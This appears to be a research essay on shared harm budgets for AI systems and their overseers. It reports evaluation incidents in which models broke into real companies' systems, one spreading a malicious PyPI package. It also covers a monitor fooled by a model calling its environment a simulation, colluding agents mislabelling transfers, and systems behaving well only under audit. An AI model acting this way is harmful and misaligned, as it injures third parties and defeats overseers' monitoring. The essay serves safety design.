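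The proof splits the loss into what a single planner would lose if it controlled both players and what the assistant loses while adapting to the human's policy changes. The human's algorithm therefore changes policy rarely, and the assistant's adapts quickly. If both changed rapidly, the assistant would keep learning to respond to a policy the human had already dropped.

The total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the human and the AI agree beforehand on a code the human can use to announce a new policy. For a million rounds, these rates give about 32,000 and 1,000, before constants and logarithms. But if each has four actions, the other factors in the $T^{3/4}$ bound raise it to about 7.7 million, which is more than the pair could lose in a million rounds. The bound becomes informative only after about 240 billion rounds.

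The shortfall is also measured against only $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would earn, so a pair could meet the guarantee and still miss more than a third of that reward indefinitely. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share with sublinear regret unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

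What the human wants may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round, so the bound does not apply if the assistant's behaviour changes what the human wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that learning has fundamental limits in that case. They leave open what happens when the assistant has private information, as Tong's warehouse robot does.

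## How could an AI system and its overseer share a harm budget?

An AI system explores when it tries a new action. Its overseer can explore too, by skipping a check to find out whether it was needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on average a new action causes 1 unit of harm while the overseer checks everything, and skipping a check on routine behaviour also causes 1 unit. When a new action coincides with a skipped check, nobody catches the mistakes, and the average harm is 10 units.

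Each side estimated the harm of its own experiment, 1 unit, while the other behaved as usual. If each has a separate budget of 50 units and counts 1 unit per experiment, each can run 50 experiments. In the worst case, both sides always experiment in the same rounds, and those 50 rounds do 500 units of harm although the two sides recorded only 100 in total. If they take turns, the same 100 experiments do 100 units of harm. Between these extremes, the harm depends on how often the experiments overlap.

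| Timing of the experiments | Rounds with both | Rounds with one | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turns | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| At random over 1,000 rounds | 2.5 | 95 | 120 |
| At random over 100 rounds | 25 | 50 | 300 |
| Always together | 50 | 0 | 500 |

If an agent's shortcuts and its reviewer's skipped checks occur at random times over a long period, their overlap adds little harm. But a deadline can prompt both in the same hour.

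*CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk, sets its total budget by adding separate maximums for data sets, hardware and models. This works if the total harm equals the sum of the separate harms. In the example, however, whenever the AI system and its overseer explore at the same time, adding the harm counted separately for each misses 8 of the 10 units.

The closest evidence for a shared account comes from a simulation of software agents in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). Fifty purchasing agents each had a limit of $50,000 per order, in a company that could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses. A price alert then prompted them all to try to buy at once. Under separate limits, every purchase was approved, and losses reached 2.4 times the company's tolerance on average, or 48 times with a thousand agents. With a shared ledger that set aside part of the budget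 before each purchase, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs. The agents followed fixed rules and had no overseer who adapted to them, so the result supports a shared account but doesn't test it when the AI system and its overseer are both learning.

### What both sides count

A shared ledger needs a price for each action before it happens. Mohammadi sets the price at an estimate of the loss left after refunds, repairs and cancellations, high enough that only one action in twenty should lose more. In the simulation this is 52% of a purchase's value, although the average loss is 25%. A $15,000 order takes $7,800 from the budget, which is enough for 32 such orders. The prices come from a registry that the agents cannot edit, and an action that doesn't match a type in the registry is priced as the most expensive type it could be. When colluding agents passed off final transfers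 as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

Whether the budget counts harm per action or per episode also matters. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. Each step may look harmless, so their ledger covers everything the agent has done in an episode. A per-action harm rate can hide such a leak, because one leak in 20 actions is only 5%. They tested this on recorded runs of two language models doing tasks that contained planted malicious instructions. At three of four settings, a control that kept the per-action rate within its limit still left 13% to 23% of episodes harmful, the same as with no control.

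Mohammadi's design restores the budget an action used if someone successfully reverses the action, while Yu and colleagues' ledger still counts a harmful event whatever happens afterwards. Restoring the budget makes sense for a cancelled order but not for leaked medical records. The AI system's developer and overseer would have to choose a rule for each type of harm in advance, because afterwards each has a reason to prefer the count that makes them look better.

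### Harm that the testers thought impossible

In 2026, tests of AI models' hacking skills showed how a harm count can stay at zero while real harm occurs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had left internet access open, and the models entered the real systems of three organisations. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

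The testers believed that the attacks could not reach anyone, so they had no reason to count them as harm. The earliest of these incidents was in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic could reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

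Anthropic also tested whether a monitor, itself an AI model, would have caught the incidents from the transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 repeatedly called the environment a simulation in its written reasoning and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But in another incident, it detected the harm only because the model had mentioned it in its reasoning. A harm count based on only one version of the transcripts would miss one of these incidents, so a monitor should check them both with and without the reasoning and record a flag from either.

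Other companies had similar incidents with Irregular's tests. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Google said it had not needed to disclose this because the model did no damage and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Industry observers considered it a serious failure of containment (Rediff, *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, 2026). A ledger that counts each unauthorised entry would record three units of harm for these intrusions, while one that counts only damage would record none, if Google is right that there was none.

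The incidents happened while the companies were evaluating their models, not training them, so they are evidence about how to count harm rather than about learning. They suggest that how much an action counts against the harm budget should depend on what it could physically reach, whatever the testers or the model believe. Under Mohammadi's rule for unrecognised actions, an attack would count as a real one until someone had verified that the connection was closed. Anthropic agrees that checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs live could have revealed the problem sooner. Those measures would not have been enough in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it then took unauthorised actions.

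### A fallback that stays available

When the budget runs out, each side needs a fallback that limits harm whatever the other does. The minimax strategy in Roman and colleagues' work is one such fallback. They also proved that an agent can be slightly more trusting without losing much. With payoffs between 0 and 1, if its beliefs about its partner differ from the worst case by at most $\epsilon$, its best response guarantees at least the minimax value minus $\epsilon$. This guarantee does not cover harm to third parties. For an AI system, the comparable fallback is to take only actions that need no oversight and leave the rest to people who still have the skills for it.

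Prinster and colleagues require less of the fallback. It can be any existing policy whose true risk is within the tolerance, and a cautious estimate from past results gives a simple check on this. Repeating the check with new results could reveal that the default has become riskier, but only if the harm was recorded. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) likewise compares each action with a fixed safe default. The action goes ahead only if the remaining reserve covers its estimated extra risk. Otherwise, the system does something safer or refers the decision to someone else. If the default becomes riskier, the comparison makes new actions look safer than they are.

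A fallback also has to work when it is needed. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later. It could not stop the exercise and went on to break into outside systems. Handing control to a person can fail too. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that any transfer of control has to allow for slow responses and actions already under way.

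### An allowance for drift

Part of the budget has to cover changes that nobody has noticed yet. In Mohammadi's simulation, the company could recover 75% of a purchase's value on average until a shared trigger cut that to 25%, but the ledger kept charging the budget at the old rates. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the rates five time steps into a 50-step burst reduced this only to 39%, and raising them after ten steps was no better than never raising them. A reviewer who stops checking would have a similar effect, because more of the harm from each mistake would remain.

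The 1/1/10 example shows how large the allowance must be. Suppose the total budget is 100 units and the AI system explores in every round of its turn. The overseer should be checking everything but has stopped paying attention. To detect this, the software inserts a harmless fake error every ten rounds and halts the work if the overseer misses two in a row. A complete lapse can therefore last 20 rounds. Each of those rounds does 10 units of harm, but the ledger records only 1, so 180 units go uncounted, which is more than the entire budget.

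If the system tries a new action only once every ten rounds, the same lapse covers two new actions and 18 routine ones. The harm is $2\times10+18\times1=38$, 2 of which are already charged to the ledger. Setting aside the other 36 units leaves 64 for experiments, which now take 640 rounds instead of 64. The reserve covers one complete lapse, and a second would require another 36 units. An overseer who still catches half the errors would take longer to detect, because they would miss two in a row only a quarter of the time. The paid testers in Anthropic's earlier experiment rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, so they would miss two in a row about 75% of the time and usually fail this test at the first attempt.

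The size of the allowance therefore depends on a limit on how much the overseer can change unnoticed. Stradi and colleagues' bounds for changing costs also require such a limit, and none of the evidence on reviewers provides one.

### Taking turns

The simplest rule is for the AI system and its overseer to take turns exploring. The overseer checks everything while the system tries new actions, and then the system keeps to familiar behaviour while the overseer tests lighter checking. Taking turns requires 100 rounds for 100 experiments, which would fit into 50 rounds if both explored at once. However, it yields more information for a given amount of harm. A harm budget of 100 units covers 100 experiments done separately, but only ten rounds in which both sides explore, which gives 20 experiments.

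Each change of turn also takes time to have its full effect. Arora and colleagues had to make their batches longer than the opponent's memory, because the first results after a change still reflect the earlier behaviour. If a reviewer needs 100 rounds to return to careful checking and each of the system's turns lasts 500 rounds, the first fifth of each turn is unsuitable for experiments.

Turn-taking doesn't test what happens when the overseer checks the system's new actions less. After both turns, the new actions have worked under full checking, and lighter checking has worked for old behaviour. The bad new actions should be gone by then, so the harm from each skipped check is probably below 10 units, but the earlier results can't establish by how much. A cautious approach would count 10 units against the budget for each of the first skipped checks on a new action, then count fewer as results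 come in. The remaining 60 units would cover six skipped checks at 10 units each.

Instead of taking strict turns, both sides could explore at once and be charged for the overlap. Mohammadi's ledger checks the remaining budget and reserves the charge in a single step, so two agents cannot spend the same units. In the example, whoever reserves first would be charged 1, and the second would be charged 9. Setting such charges requires knowing in advance how the two experiments interact, and Mohammadi considers how to set them the main open problem. The approach also requires each side to announce its experiments. An AI system can do this by reserving budget before it acts, but a reviewer who stops reading because they are tired gives no notice.

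An AI system's behavior is easier to hold fixed than its overseer's. A developer can stop updating a model's parameters, although an agent that keeps notes or reads its own history may continue to adapt. Software can require a reviewer to open every file but can't ensure that they think about the contents. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' result allows the human to change policy as long as the changes are rare, which suggests that a completely fixed policy may be unnecessary. But their bound is on lost reward and includes no harm limit. Neither their result nor Arora and colleagues' method guarantees that two learners will stay within a harm budget by taking turns.

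Mirsky and colleagues argue that assessing joint learning requires measuring changes in both the person and the agent, including whether the person's skills last after the assistance ends. For a shared harm budget, this means testing both the overseer and the AI system at each change of turn. The system could also ask for a turn when it has a promising action to try, as long as its requests are credible in the sense of Tong's model.

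### When to stop

Yu and colleagues' method stops an agent before it does something that looks too risky. A scorer rates each proposed action from 0 to 1, and the agent hands over to a person or an isolated environment at the first score above a threshold $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$, they replay $n$ recorded episodes and count how many would have become harmful before the stop. They use the highest threshold for which

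$$\frac{1+\text{number of harmful episodes}}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted share of harmful episodes. With 99 recordings and $\alpha=10\%$, at most nine of them may be harmful. The 1 in the numerator is an imaginary harmful episode, as in Prinster and colleagues' calibration. With $\alpha=1\%$, none of the 99 may be harmful.

In tests on the recorded runs, the average share of harmful episodes stayed within the limit, but under strict limits the rule stopped almost every episode for one of the two models. The guarantee covers only the average, so a particular group of episodes can exceed the limit. It also requires new episodes to resemble the recorded ones. That condition would fail if an agent learned how the stopping rule works or a reviewer changed what the agent encounters. Yu and colleagues note that even a warning before the stop can change what an agent does next,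 so the recordings would have to include such warnings.

Even with a limit on harm per episode, total harm can grow with the number of episodes. At one per cent, 10,000 episodes include 100 harmful ones, and a million include 10,000. The shared ledger therefore also needs a point at which all experiments end. Waiting for reports of harm is too slow. Mohammadi tested a switch that halted all purchases once observed losses reached the tolerance. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance with immediate reports and 2.2 times with a delay of 50 time steps. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. It is safer to end exploration when the remaining balance no longer covers both the next experiment and the allowance for unnoticed harm.

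### Releasing a system in stages

Companies often release a new feature to a few users first and widen access in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) provides a method for doing this with one budget for adverse effects across the whole release. The results of each stage determine how large the next one can be. The method replaces the ad hoc, qualitative guidelines used at many firms.

Suppose the budget is 100 units and a cautious estimate of average harm is 0.1 units per user. A first stage with 200 users then risks at most 20 units. If that stage causes 5 units of harm and its results lower the cautious estimate to 0.02 per user, the remaining 95 units cover 4,750 more users. With an AI agent, the first stage's estimate can be too low for the second stage if the number of reviewers stays the same, because each reviewer then has more to check.

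In response to the 2026 incidents, Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set requirements for outside testing firms. Google said that Irregular had changed its testing processes. In a letter about the incidents, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. These measures could prevent a good deal of harm, but none sets a numerical limit on the total.

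### Should gains for some people pay for harm to others?

A budget that gives credit for benefits can hide who is harmed. If a diagnostic system helps 30 patients and injures 20 others, its net balance is positive, but the benefits don't compensate the 20 who were injured. The simplest solution is to give no credit for benefits. The kind of ledger that Yu and colleagues use would count 20 injuries regardless of how many patients the system helped.

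A conservative bandit offsets losses from its experiments with the reward it earns from the default. Without these credits, a budget of 100 covers 100 units of harm and then runs out until someone grants a new one. Frequent renewal weakens the limit. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker who spread a series of harmful transactions over three periods got 72% of them through when the budget was reset each period.

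Even with credits removed, all the harm could still fall on the same people. To prevent this, the ledger needs smaller limits within the total, such as 15 units for any one ward in a hospital with a limit of 100. Mohammadi's ledger has this structure, with limits for each agent, each workflow and the whole company. Harms with no common unit, such as lost money and leaked data, can also have separate limits.

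Even then, the harm may fall on people who gain nothing and never agreed to the risk, like the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package. *CENTRY* requires an organisation to check whether a use is permitted before setting a risk budget. The objection is a strong reason to reject credits but a weaker reason to reject a budget, since harm also occurs where nobody has set a limit. Whether a given amount of harm is acceptable is a question for the law and the people affected, and the ledger cannot settle it.

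### Will the system behave well only while someone is counting?

An AI system that can tell when its actions count against a budget might be careful then and careless otherwise. Anthropic warns that models may come to recognise evaluations and behave better during them. Its replays of the incidents suggest that models can also behave worse because they think nothing is real. In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so the figures may overstate what they would do in real systems, but Mythos 5 had mistakenly said the same thing in the original incident.

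One reply is to choose which actions to audit only after they have happened. Suppose a system does harm in 300 of 10,000 actions. A random audit of 1,000 finds about 30, which correctly suggests a total of 300. If the system knew beforehand which actions the auditors would examine and behaved well in those, they would find none, although about 270 harmful actions remained. Choosing afterwards prevents this, provided the record is complete and the system can't alter it, which is why Mohammadi places the ledger outside the agents' control. The method also depends on the auditors recognising harm when they see it.

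A more patient system could behave well throughout a long period of auditing and do harm once people trusted it with more. Random audits would not detect this in advance. Roman and colleagues' method caps risk capital, which helps by stopping a good record from building up an ever larger allowance. The ledger would also have to block any action whose *worst* outcome exceeds the remaining balance, however good the record, since a single action could otherwise do 1,000 units of harm on a budget of 100. That rule excludes every action whose worst outcome nobody can bound, which may include most of the useful actions of a capable agent with internet access.
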